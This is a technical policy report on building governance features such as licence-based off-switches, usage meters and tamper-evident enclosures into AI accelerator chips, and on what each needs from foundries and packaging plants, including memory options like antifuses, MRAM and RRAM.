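# Governance features on AI chips: standard logic compared with new packaging, sensors and process steps

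## What governance features on AI chips are, and what it takes to manufacture them

Governance features on AI chips are functions that serve someone other than the chip's owner, such as a regulator, an export-control office or the other parties to a treaty, by measuring, proving or limiting how the chip is used. The chips are AI accelerators, the large processors that train and run AI models in data centres. Features differ in how much they change manufacturing. Some require no change, because the chip's maker can add them by sending new code to chips already in service. At the other extreme, a foundry, the company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, has to add a material or a step to a process it has spent years tuning.

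Most proposals involve one of a few functions. A chip might count the computation it performs, so that a developer can show that a training run stayed under an agreed limit. It might require an operating licence, a signed digital message that lets it run for a limited time or amount of computation, and stop when the licence expires. Or it might supply proof of its identity, its firmware, its approximate location or the other chips on its network. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers all of these functions and draws on a 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

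Much of the early interest came from American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed using security hardware on the chips to help enforce the controls and, later, the terms of international agreements. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, presented such hardware as a route to international AI governance. ARIA, a British research funding agency, later commissioned a three-part study of the idea.

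The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for showing whether anyone has diverted them. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a security mechanism broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. In November 2026 the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a slate of chip-export bills for inclusion in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

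People disagree about whether industry can do what the Act requires. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing, but Foster's account is consistent with the technical work. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, concludes that software alone could locate chips feasibly and fairly cheaply, by timing signals between a chip and servers at known places. But location is the easy case, and success there is no evidence that a foundry can build a counter that keeps its value without power, or that a packaging plant can build a lid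 that detects a drill.

### From hardware code to a packaged accelerator

Writers on chip governance still use Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 with 80 billion transistors, as their standard example. Its successors are made in the same broad sequence of steps.

Engineers first describe the circuit in a hardware description language such as Verilog, setting out what each register holds and how its value changes at each tick of the clock. A simple counter takes a few lines of code. Once the code works correctly in simulation, synthesis software translates it into a network of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as a logic gate or a one-bit store. Other software then places the cells on the chip and routes the wires between them, producing the layout, a set of geometric shapes for every layer of the chip. Engineers still draw some parts by hand, mostly circuits whose behaviour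 depends on exact voltages or currents.

Standard cells belong to a particular process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as N4P, N3P or N2 at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most leading AI chips. For each node, the foundry gives its customers a process design kit and supporting material. For the 5-nanometre node, TSMC listed a manual of design rules, electrical models for simulation, design kits and circuit blocks already validated in silicon. Muse Semiconductor's *TSMC University FinFET Program* offers university researchers access to standard cell libraries and SRAM compilers at two older nodes. SRAM is a chip's ordinary working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, and a compiler generates blocks of it in the size the designer needs. Hardware code moves from one node to the next fairly easily because synthesis software can map it onto the new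 cells, but hand-drawn layout has to be redrawn and tested again.

Chip designers also buy finished circuit blocks, known as "IP" (intellectual property), from outside suppliers. AnandTech's article *TSMC* describes the foundry's supplier programme, which has a catalogue of thousands of blocks from 39 contributors. The foundry checks the blocks itself and posts the results, so customers can see whether a block has worked in a manufactured chip and how many other customers have taken it into production. A governance block with no such history would look risky to a chip designer, even if its function were simple.

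When the layout has passed its checks, the design firm sends it to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry makes a set of masks, patterned plates that each hold the image of one layer or part of one. Lithography machines project those images onto a silicon wafer. Between exposures, the foundry deposits material, etches it away or alters its electrical properties. It builds the transistors first, at the surface of the silicon, then adds layers of metal wiring on top.

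The sequence of materials, treatments and temperatures is broadly the same for every customer on a node. Extra logic changes the shapes on the masks but not this sequence. Adding a layer does change the sequence, which can disturb structures unrelated to the new feature. For example, a heat treatment for a new kind of memory cell also heats the transistors already in place.

A set of masks prints the same circuit on every die, the rectangle of silicon that becomes a single chip. This works for a counter, or for a public key that all chips should share, but it cannot give each chip its own secret. A chip's private key has to come either from a value written into that die after fabrication or from the tiny random differences between dies.

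While the dies are still on the wafer, test equipment touches needles to their contacts and identifies the ones that fail. The share that works is the yield. Testing is also a convenient time to write permanent values into individual dies. After the wafer is sawn up, a packaging plant mounts each working processor die on an interposer, a thin base with very fine wiring, beside several stacks of thinned memory dies called high-bandwidth memory. The plant attaches this assembly to a larger substrate and usually adds a lid or a stiffening frame. The package is then tested again.

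Several companies share this work. Nvidia designs its accelerators and owns no chip factory. TSMC makes the processor dies, memory companies make the memory stacks on their own production lines, and either the foundry or a separate contractor may do the packaging. Tavenner reports that a chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 lists manufacturers, system integrators and distributors among its direct customers. A rule addressed to "the chip maker" can therefore apply to quite different firms. The designer can add logic, but only the foundry can add a layer to the wafer process, and an enclosure around a whole circuit board may be a job for the server manufacturer.

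### Firmware first, then four classes of hardware

Some governance features could be added without changing the hardware, through firmware, the low-level code that runs on controllers inside the chip. Firmware's usefulness for governance depends on security functions that recent accelerators already have. A root of trust is the small, protected part of a chip that holds its identity keys and checks its firmware. Secure boot ensures that the chip starts up only with firmware that has a valid signature from its maker. Attestation is a signed report from the chip that lets a remote party check the chip's hardware and firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) finds all of these on the H100, whose keys Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture.

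For this reason, CNAS proposed starting with firmware updates that would add an early form of operating licence to exported chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes how such a licence could work. Each licence specifies a chip, grants it a number of clock cycles and has an identifying number. The chip accepts a licence only if that number is higher than any it has used before, then records the number and adds the cycles to its allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts unless it finds another valid licence.

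This requires no change to manufacturing, provided that the chip already has secure storage for the last licence number. One weakness, which Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, is that secure boot shuts out regulators as well as attackers, so a regulator needs the help of whichever company signs the firmware. Another is a physical attack they describe, in which disturbing the supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check can make an unprotected device accept unsigned firmware.

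Anything beyond firmware requires new hardware, and the kind of hardware determines who has to do the work.

| Class | What it consists of | What changes in manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-only feature | Hardware code built from the foundry's standard cells | The shapes on the masks, from the next tape-out onwards |
| Custom block | A circuit with hand-made layout on the standard process | The shapes on the masks, after test silicon has proved the block at that node |
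| Package feature | Protection outside the die, in the package, its lid or an enclosure | Assembly and testing of the package or board |
| Process-step feature | A material, mask layer or treatment that the standard logic process lacks | The foundry's processing of the wafer itself |

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes an example of the logic-only class. Thousands of small licence-checking blocks made of ordinary gates would be spread across the die, with the licensing authority's public key hardwired into the circuit. A foundry would handle such a chip like any other. However, the feature can only be introduced at a tape-out and cannot be added to chips that have already left the factory.

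One-time programmable memory, a typical custom block, holds bits that the factory can write once and that survive without power. In a common version, each bit is an antifuse, a cell that starts as an open circuit and conducts permanently after a high voltage breaks through its insulation. Designers can make antifuses from the thin insulating layers already used for transistors, with no additional masks. But those layers break down differently at each process node, so the supplier has to build and measure test chips before the block can be trusted with a key. Petrie also sketches variants in which each block stores a secret in antifuses instead of holding a shared public key. Storing that secret makes a feature that would otherwise need only logic depend on a custom block.

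For the package class, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting the AI chip, its memory and an auxiliary "guarantee processor" inside one tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect, encrypt and sign whatever passes. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys. An optional further response permanently disables the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses on it. That option requires changes to the die as well as the package, because the fuses have to be built into the chip when it is made. A complete system will often combine more than one class in this way, and its schedule then depends on the part that takes longest.

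Flash memory on the processor die is an example of a process-step feature. O'Gara and colleagues name flash as a likely way to build a monotonic counter, a stored count that can go up but never down, even when someone cuts the power. A flash cell traps electric charge in an isolated layer. The standard logic processes that foundries use for AI accelerators don't create this layer, so a foundry would need additional masks and steps to make flash cells next to the logic.

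### Why "ordinary logic" against "special hardware" is a poor division

Some special security hardware can be made with the same process as ordinary digital logic, so sorting features into those two categories does not show which ones need a new process. Physical unclonable functions (PUFs) turn random manufacturing variation into a key unique to the device. A common type, for example, reads the pattern of ones and zeros that ordinary SRAM cells settle into when the power comes on. Designers already get SRAM from the foundry's standard kit, so this type of PUF needs no new process step.

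A counter may be much harder to make, because it has to keep its value when the power goes off. One built in plain logic costs almost nothing, but an owner could reset it by cutting the power. O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning a row of fuses one after another, one for each event. That would fit on a standard process as a custom block, though they think it practical only for rare events such as the activation of a licence. A count that changes often needs rewritable memory, and if that memory has to be flash on the same die, the foundry has to change its process. Moving the flash to a separate chip inside a sealed enclosure avoids that change, but it requires a package feature and adds wires between the two chips that an attacker might reach.

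The term "PUF" (physical unclonable function) is also an unreliable guide to how a feature is made. An SRAM PUF uses a block of memory, but an enclosure PUF has to be built at a packaging plant. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish the SRAM type from the enclosure type, whose key comes from physical variation in the enclosure and is lost if someone cuts through it. An enclosure PUF therefore protects what is inside even without a battery, while an SRAM PUF doesn't protect the rest of the chip against tampering.

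Sorting features by purpose hides the same differences. Ansari lists 20 mechanisms under monitoring, verification and enforcement, and gives on-chip compute metering a single rating, "requires R&D", although the entry describes three designs. One spreads security blocks through the die, another puts a guarantee processor in an enclosure, and the third adapts the H100's existing performance counters and adds some logic to enforce a limit. Ansari considers the third design the cheapest but also the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia built them for debugging. If a treaty clause required only "on-chip metering", each side could choose the cheapest design and suspect the other of doing the same.

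## Licences and usage counters built from standard digital logic

Ansari considers the embedded off-switch that Petrie proposed in 2025 the most detailed design for a hardware kill switch. It puts thousands of small blocks on the chip, each of which stops a piece of essential logic unless a valid licence has arrived recently. Engineers call this a dead man's switch. Petrie chose it because a licence can be withheld from a chip anywhere, whereas nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

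### One block, from power-on to shutdown

When the chip powers on, each block's usage allowance starts at zero, so the logic it controls doesn't run.

1. The block generates a nonce, in this case a random number of 128 bits. The randomness comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output keeps flipping between zero and one. Electrical noise shifts the exact moment of each flip, so a circuit that samples the output gets unpredictable bits.
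2. Other logic on the chip, perhaps one of its existing control processors, collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them out. They reach the authoriser, such as a regulator, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce with a private key that it keeps on its own premises.
4. The block checks the signature against the matching public key, which is part of the chip's wiring. If the signature is valid and the nonce is the right one, the allowance rises by a specified amount.
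5. Each operation of the controlled logic lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the logic stops until another licence arrives.

Petrie's minimal example of controlled logic is a data packet switch that sends a packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. If even a few of these switches stopped working, the chip's results would be wrong.

The allowance counts uses of one local circuit, not the chip's total computation. Blocks in busy parts of the chip would run out sooner than blocks in quiet parts, so the authoriser would have to size its licences for the busiest ones. The off-switch also does not report how the chip used its allowance. A regulator could calculate the maximum computation from the licences it had issued, but a developer who wanted to prove that a training run used only half that amount would need another meter. Petrie suggests that later versions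 could keep a signed log of the operations each block has let through.

### Why the blocks need no permanent memory and no secret

A counter built from standard logic resets when it loses power, so an owner could erase a count of work already done. The off-switch instead counts the work still permitted, so a power cut leaves the chip locked and the owner loses any remaining allowance. The off-switch can therefore keep its count in ordinary registers.

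Unlike the firmware scheme, the off-switch can reject old licences without keeping a record of used licence numbers. Each licence is valid for only one nonce, and the block generates a new nonce after a restart, so the old licence no longer matches.

The drawback is that a restart wipes the allowance, so the chip must contact the authoriser again each time. To cover network failures, Petrie proposes licences that last for days and emergency routes such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. Long licences do not help a chip that restarts while its connection is down, however. The design does prevent owners from stockpiling licences for chips that are switched off, which they can do under the firmware scheme and which is a known weakness of it.

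The blocks also hold no secret. Someone who photographs the chip's layers and reads out the public key can use it to check licences but not to make them. Every chip can carry the same public key, so the factory doesn't have to write anything into individual dies.

The authoriser must still keep a private key secret. A thief with that key could unlock every chip that carries the matching public key. If the authoriser lost all copies of it, every chip would stop permanently once its allowance ran out. Petrie recommends backups in several places and a rule that several independent parties must cooperate to sign.

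### The area and nonce sums

Nearly all of a block's area goes to checking signatures. Petrie uses ECDSA, a widely used signature method based on elliptic curves, for which compact circuits need about 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds to 40,000. The ring oscillator can take as few as 70. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, the share of the chip's transistors is:

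10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

This figure is a share of transistors, and it equals the share of area only if the blocks pack as densely as the rest of the chip. It also leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences. Even if each block took four times the expected space, though, the total would be only 2%. Compact signature circuits are slow, but that matters little for a check that runs twice a day.

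The nonce sum asks how likely a new nonce is to match one for which an old licence already exists. Petrie assumes a million chips, two licences per block per day and five years of operation, and arrives at 36 trillion past licences. The accompanying note gives 1,000 blocks per chip, which would make only 3.6 trillion. The larger total fits the 10,000 blocks of the area estimate. With that total, the chance of a match for any one nonce is:

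3.65 × 10¹³ ÷ 2¹²⁸ ≈ 10⁻²⁵

An owner could draw nonces repeatedly in the hope of a match. If all 10 billion blocks on a million chips drew a thousand nonces per second, the first match would take about 30,000 years on average, and it would unlock one block for the length of one licence.

All of this depends on the 128 bits being unpredictable. If a defect in the oscillator left only 40 random bits, there would be about 1.1 trillion possible nonces, and the old licences would cover practically all of them. Petrie guards against this by combining bits from several sources, so that one bad source doesn't make the nonce predictable.

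Petrie's paper puts the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes per chip, but a 128-bit nonce takes 16 bytes, so 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. The authoriser for a million such chips would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 per second. That would take a large signing service, which would have to keep each of its private keys secret. Petrie also expects data centres, particularly those that keep their systems off the internet, to worry about leaks. The worry is reasonable, since a stream of random numbers looks exactly like encrypted stolen data.

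### What the off-switch costs the chip's designers

The small area makes the off-switch look almost free, but most of the cost is in design work and in lost flexibility.

Replacing a wired-in public key requires new masks. If someone steals the matching private key, chips already in use will go on accepting forged licences, and the authoriser can protect only chips made later. Petrie recommends different keys for different batches to limit the damage from one theft, but with wired-in keys, each batch would need its own version of at least one mask. Writing the public key into antifuses after manufacture would avoid the extra masks, but Petrie prefers wiring because nobody can later write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose.

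Designers also have to show that every path through the chip is gated. Otherwise an owner could rewrite their software to use only the circuits that no block controls. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that all routes for computation and data pass through several blocks. An auditor would need access to the layout, which chip designers normally keep confidential, and each new chip design would need a new audit.

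The blocks must also meet the chip's timing limits. The clock fixes how long a signal has to get from one register to the next, and extra gates along the path add delay. If a path is already at its limit, the designers have to rework it or slow the clock. Petrie would put the blocks on paths with time to spare. This can conflict with the audit requirement, because the paths that matter most for performance, and that an owner would most like to use without a licence, often have no time to spare. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of blocks could complicate the physical design even though they take up little space, and that a flaw in them could stop a chip from working for a legitimate user.

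### Three alternatives that start from existing parts

Three other designs would reuse more of what chips already contain. They differ in what they count and whom the outside party has to trust.

| Design | What it counts | Who could falsify the count | What exists today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switch | Uses of the logic that each block controls | A holder of the licence-signing key, or someone able to alter most of the blocks | A published design |
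| Firmware-based licensing | Clock cycles | The company that signs the firmware, or an owner who tampers with the clock signals | The security functions it needs, on the H100 |
| Performance counters | Arithmetic operations, memory traffic, link traffic and more | The operator, whose software sets up and reads the counters | Thousands of counters, without protection from the operator |
| On-die guarantee processor | Whatever its code measures | Whoever approves its code, or the chip's designer if it relies on the chip's own readings | Control processors on Nvidia's chips |

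#### Firmware-based licensing

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* proposes metering clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they track time in use, which is simple to regulate. Its example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or about six and a half days at 1.8 gigahertz. A chip waiting for data with its clock running uses up its licence as fast as one training a model.

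An owner might interfere with the wires that carry the clock signal. The proposed defence is to compare several clocks on the chip and cancel the rest of the licence if they disagree. A faulty firmware release is harder to contain, because secure boot accepts any release with the maker's signature and a high enough version number. An owner who finds a security flaw in one release can keep using it on any chip that has not yet recorded a newer minimum version.

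Nvidia's product brief for the H100 describes protection against loading older firmware. The chip must therefore have some secure permanent memory, but the brief doesn't show how much of it is free for recording licences. If none is free, the firmware could send a request containing random data at each start and wait for a signed reply. This would be the same nonce exchange the off-switch uses, without the new hardware, but an attacker would have to defeat only one check instead of thousands.

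#### Performance counters as meters

In a 2024 RAND report, Kulp and colleagues proposed building meters from counters that accelerators already have. According to Ansari's summary, the H100 counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic on its links to other chips, and tracks power. New logic would compare some of these counts with a maximum set by a licence. Under the report's licensing scheme, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal performance.

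Each quantity indicates a different kind of work. In a table that O'Gara and colleagues adapted from the RAND report, uses of the floating-point units indicate high-accuracy matrix multiplication, and traffic between chips indicates training or inference spread over several accelerators. Counting several quantities also makes tampering harder, because a false reading of one may not match the others.

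AI chips already have many counters. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026) presents a tool that lists 2,785 raw counters for the H100 and about 236,000 metrics calculated from them. The tool lets a programmer choose which event each counting register records. This helps in finding out why a program runs slowly, but it would make a usage meter unreliable, because an operator could set the register to count something harmless. To make a trustworthy meter, designers would have to fix the choice of event in the circuit and stop the operator's software from changing or clearing the count. They can do both with standard digital logic, but the changes would have to wait for the next tape-out.

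Reading the counters can also slow a job down. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites an earlier monitoring scheme that used Nvidia's profiling software and added 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. Rahman and Tajdari instead used nine simpler readings, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second with no measurable slowdown. From these, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. This could support a rule about which chips may train models, but it doesn't count operations, as a limit on their number would require.

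Their method still needs hardware protection if the chip's operator is the party under inspection, to keep the operator from switching off the readings, altering them or sending invented ones. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) assumes that no such protection exists and that both the chip and its host computer may be untrustworthy. Its measurements rely on the timing and memory behaviour of computations run on the chip. They give statistical signs of how busy the chip is, which is much weaker evidence than a protected counter would give.

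#### A guarantee processor on the die

The guarantee processor discussed earlier shared a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, but Petrie and Aarne also consider putting it on the main die. Signals that stay inside one chip are harder to intercept or alter than signals on a circuit board. The same masks would also print both parts, so nobody could divert accelerators from the supply chain before the guarantee processor was fitted.

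This processor's code determines what it counts, and the approving parties can update that code. It could add up the operations of a training run spread over many accelerators, or repeat a sample of the calculations to check the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to double-check one of the 192 compute units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's capacity. A processor core and its working memory come from the foundry's standard kit, so most of the design would be a logic-only feature. The key it uses to sign its reports would need permanent storage, which makes that part a custom block.

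The accuracy of the guarantee processor's reports depends on its inputs. If it relies on the accelerator's own record of which instructions it ran, the outside party has to trust the accelerator's designer. Petrie and Aarne prefer a design in which all data entering and leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. Ansari points out that nobody has published how much this would reduce performance.

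The outside party also needs grounds for trusting the guarantee processor itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. They also suggest running the same code on several processors from different manufacturers and comparing the results. The second approach suits separate chips better than an on-die design, since a single foundry makes everything on a die.

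Nvidia's GPUs may already contain something similar to this processor. They reportedly have 10 to 40 control processors based on RISC-V, an open processor standard, and some of these power one that can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. With Nvidia's help, a firmware update could give one of these control processors a governance role. That would be the quickest route to an on-die guarantee processor, but code running on Nvidia's proprietary hardware would be harder for outsiders to check than a small open design.

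### What anyone had built by late 2026

As of April 2026, Ansari rated both on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning that they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, an added component that measures an accelerator's power use from outside the chip.

A later experiment comes closer to a logic-only licence, although its purpose was general hardware security. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a small matrix-multiplication accelerator and a gate that controls access to it, both on an FPGA, a chip with logic that engineers can configure after manufacture. Normally the software starts a job by writing the addresses of the data and the sizes of the matrices into the accelerator's registers. In this system, a separate circuit board approves each job by encrypting the complete list of settings together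 with a sequence number, using a key that the software doesn't have. The gate passes no settings to the accelerator until it has verified the whole list, and it rejects any job whose sequence number is not higher than the last one accepted.

In tests with a small language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. El-Hadedy also proved mathematically, from the hardware code, that the gate cannot release a job that has failed verification, for any input. The gate used about 7% of the logic on a small FPGA, added about ten microseconds to the start of each job, and worked with an unmodified accelerator.

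This is good evidence that a modest amount of digital logic can enforce single-use approvals. The design could also meter usage, because the approving board sets the matrix sizes and could add up the arithmetic in every job it approves. As with the off-switch, the gate loses its record of past approvals at a restart, so the system loads a new key each time.

There are also large differences. The gate stores a secret key that trusted software has to load at start-up, and an attacker would need to defeat one gate rather than thousands. El-Hadedy excluded physical attacks. The tests also did not measure how long the board needs to approve and deliver a job, and even this small model needs 210 jobs for each pass. A frontier training run would probably need each approval to cover much more work.

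### Intel On Demand

Intel has already sold signed licences for features on a chip. Intel On Demand let customers pay to unlock functions physically present in their server processors, including circuits for encryption, compression and moving data. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that customers could buy a function permanently or pay according to use.

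Intel technical documentation published between 2022 and 2024 describes most of what a governance licence would need. Each licence has its own identifying number, names the one processor it is for and lists the functions to unlock. After a limited number of failed attempts, the processor must be switched off and on again before it will accept another. For customers who pay by use, one counter records how long the processor has been powered up, and others record the use of each function. By default they count in seconds, so a 32-bit counter would take 136 years to fill. A remote party can verify the hardware's identity and request signed fingerprints of the licence and meter records, which would reveal any later change to them.

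Intel showed that a chip company can ship licences tied to individual processors, with meters and remote verification, but not that they would stop a determined government. The locked functions were extras, so a customer without a licence still had a working processor and little reason to spend millions on breaking the lock. Intel also issued the licences for its own benefit, whereas a governance licence would give an outside party power over a product Intel had sold.

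Customers disliked the Intel On Demand scheme. According to Tom's Hardware, they mainly objected to paying again for circuits already inside the processors they had bought. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that On Demand was available on the fourth and fifth generations of Intel's Xeon processors but is absent from Xeon 6. TechSpot reports that Intel archived the project's public code repository on 10 November 2025 and no longer plans to support it. A government could require a governance licence by law even if customers did not want one, but a chip designer would have reason to expect similar complaints.

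On Demand also needed non-volatile memory, which the off-switch does not use, to store licences and meter readings. This memory can be updated only a limited number of times, and Intel's documentation includes warnings for when a processor has used 50, 75 and 90% of its updates.

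## Storing keys and counts when the power is off

The factory can write a chip's private key once into permanent cells, because the key never changes. A usage meter's running total changes all the time, so it needs rewritable memory that keeps its contents without power, and the processes that make AI accelerators offer almost none.

### Why leading-edge logic has no flash

Microcontrollers, the small processors in cars and appliances, have long kept their code in flash memory on the same die. The charge trapped in a flash cell changes the voltage at which its transistor switches on. To write the cell, the chip must force charge through insulation with a voltage far above what ordinary logic transistors can withstand. A flash process therefore needs special high-voltage transistors as well as the cells, which together typically add about ten masks. Thinner insulation would let the charge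 leak away, so the cells have not shrunk along with the logic around them.

Clarke reported in 2020, in *TSMC offers 22nm RRAM, taking MRAM on to 16nm*, that TSMC thought this kind of flash did not scale economically. Moyer, in *Renesas, TSMC Embed Fast MRAM*, expects it to stop at 28 nanometres and notes that microprocessors on leading-edge nodes have no on-chip non-volatile memory for their code. The makers of these processors have had little reason to pay for such memory, since a cheap flash chip on the circuit board can hold the start-up code.

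That could change, because eMemory, a Taiwanese supplier of permanent memory blocks, is working with foundries on a flash cell compatible with ordinary logic processes (eMemory, 2026). The cell has not reached mass production, and the company presents it as a replacement for older flash technologies.

### Fuses and antifuses

An eFuse is a narrow strip of conductor. A large current moves the strip's atoms until the strip thins or breaks, and the chip reads the higher resistance as a written bit. Foundries supply eFuses for their standard processes, and adding them requires no extra mask.

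Companies that sell other kinds of permanent memory criticise eFuses. Synopsys, which supplies design software and circuit blocks, says foundry eFuses are easy to hack, waste area and cannot be written after the chip leaves the factory. An article on Design & Reuse promoting eMemory's product says eFuses have reached their physical limits, because chips at 3 and 2 nanometres need so many bits to record repairs to faulty SRAM. The maker of a metal fuse, also on Design & Reuse, is more optimistic. It says its design works from 12 down to 7 nanometres, and it expects to move the design directly to 2 nanometres. The capacity limit hardly matters for governance, because a key needs 256 bits, while Synopsys puts the repair data at 16,000 bits or more.

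In Synopsys's antifuse memory, a charge pump on the chip uses high voltage to break through the insulation of one cell at a time. It can do this in the factory or in the field, and a counter needs to be written in the field. The company promises at least ten years of data retention and unlimited reads. If the system detects a possible attack, a "wipeout" function can destroy a stored key by burning every remaining blank cell.

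Antifuses have kept up with logic because they can be made with the logic process alone. Synopsys lists versions verified in silicon on N4P and N3P. eMemory (2025) has qualified its own on N3P, in sizes up to 4,096 words of 40 bits. eMemory was still developing and qualifying its antifuse memory for 2 nanometres and below when it reported its second-quarter 2026 results.

### MRAM and RRAM

Foundries have two main replacements for embedded flash: magnetoresistive memory (MRAM) and resistive memory (RRAM). MRAM stores a bit in the resistance of a magnetic tunnel junction, as Digital Today explains. The junction is two magnetic layers separated by a very thin insulator. A current flips the magnetisation of one layer. The resistance is low when both layers are magnetised in the same direction and high when they are magnetised in opposite directions. RRAM uses a film of metal oxide. One voltage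 pulse grows a conducting thread through the film, and another breaks it.

Both kinds of cell sit among the metal wiring above the transistors, so they avoid the problem of fitting flash into ever smaller transistors. They usually need only a few extra masks. But the foundry has to deposit and pattern magnetic alloys or oxide films that its standard logic process does not use, so both count as process-step features.

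| Memory | Writes per cell | What the logic process must add | Most advanced node reached | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eFuse | One | Nothing | Leading nodes | Rival suppliers doubt its capacity at 3 and 2 nm |
| Antifuse OTP | One | Nothing | N3P, qualified | 2 nm, in development and qualification |
| Embedded flash | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 | Charge-trapping cells and high-voltage transistors | 28 nm, in production | None expected in its usual form |
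| MRAM | A million in TSMC's 16 nm tests | Magnetic layers in the wiring | 16 nm qualified at TSMC; 8 nm at Samsung, with a customer chip taped out | 5 nm, planned for about 2027 |
| RRAM | 10,000 to 100,000 | An oxide film in the wiring | 12 nm class, qualified | 6 nm, planned |

Memory cells wear out after a limited number of writes, which restricts how often a meter can save its total. Clarke gives 10,000 write cycles for TSMC's early RRAM, which would last 14 months at one write an hour. According to TSMC's annual report, the second generation, at 22 nanometres, passed a test of 100,000 cycles in 2025, which would last 11 years at that rate. The same report gives a failure rate below one in a million for 16-nanometre MRAM chips after a million cycles. At one write a minute, a million cycles would last less than two years, though a designer can spread the wear by moving the total between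 cells.

Commercial chips already use RRAM and MRAM. TechInsights' *TSMC's Embedded Resistive Random-access Memory (eReRAM) Technology* examines RRAM in chips from Nordic and STMicroelectronics, and its *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) notes the recent arrival of 16-nanometre MRAM in car chips from NXP. Samsung has developed a more advanced 8-nanometre MRAM process, and Mertens (2026), in *Samsung Electronics finalized the development of the world's first 8nm MRAM process*, reports that its yields are good enough for mass production. Two companies have since taped out an AI chip on that process, but it is a low-power chip for use in devices, not a data-centre accelerator.

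The next target is 5 nanometres. TSMC said in May 2025 that it would start developing MRAM at that node, according to *TSMC to develop 5 nm MRAM technology in Europe* (Mertens, 2025). *TSMC looks to 5nm MRAM, plans first European design centre* (Flaherty, 2025) says that TSMC also plans a 6-nanometre RRAM, with cars as the main market for both. An April 2026 DIGITIMES headline, *Samsung scales MRAM to 8nm, setting 5nm showdown with TSMC in 2027*, suggests that both companies were expected to reach 5 nanometres in 2027. Samsung's date is unclear, since Mertens gives both the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. The later date matches the roadmap in MRAM-Info's *Samsung on track to start 14 nm eMRAM production*. In June 2026 Samsung reportedly had the key technology for a 5-nanometre cell, according to the Korean newspaper *Sedaily*, cited in *Samsung reportedly moves closer to 5nm-class MRAM as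 TSMC advances its roadmap* (Wang, 2026).

If TSMC keeps to its 2027 schedule, MRAM will reach the 5-nanometre family, which includes N4P. But TSMC already associates the newest AI accelerators with its 3- and 2-nanometre nodes. It has announced no MRAM for those nodes, although it is researching denser MRAM cells for AI and high-performance computing. For the next few years, designers of leading accelerators will probably have to count with bits they can write only once, or store the count somewhere else.

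### Counting with cells that burn once

A monotonic counter can be made from a row of write-once cells. Each event permanently breaks the insulation in one cell, so an owner can't lower the count. In a counter made from MRAM or RRAM, only the control logic prevents a lower number from being written, so an attacker who gets past that logic can reset the count.

Nintendo's Switch console, which has an Nvidia processor, already uses the write-once method. It burns fuses with some firmware updates and then refuses to start older versions. Synopsys's claim that nobody can write eFuses in the field is therefore too broad.

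Petrie uses an antifuse counter in a variant of the off-switch that avoids random numbers, because the quality of a random number generator is hard to verify. Each block makes its nonce by joining its identity number to its count of licences used. When the block uses a licence, it burns a cell, which raises the count so that the old licence no longer matches the nonce.

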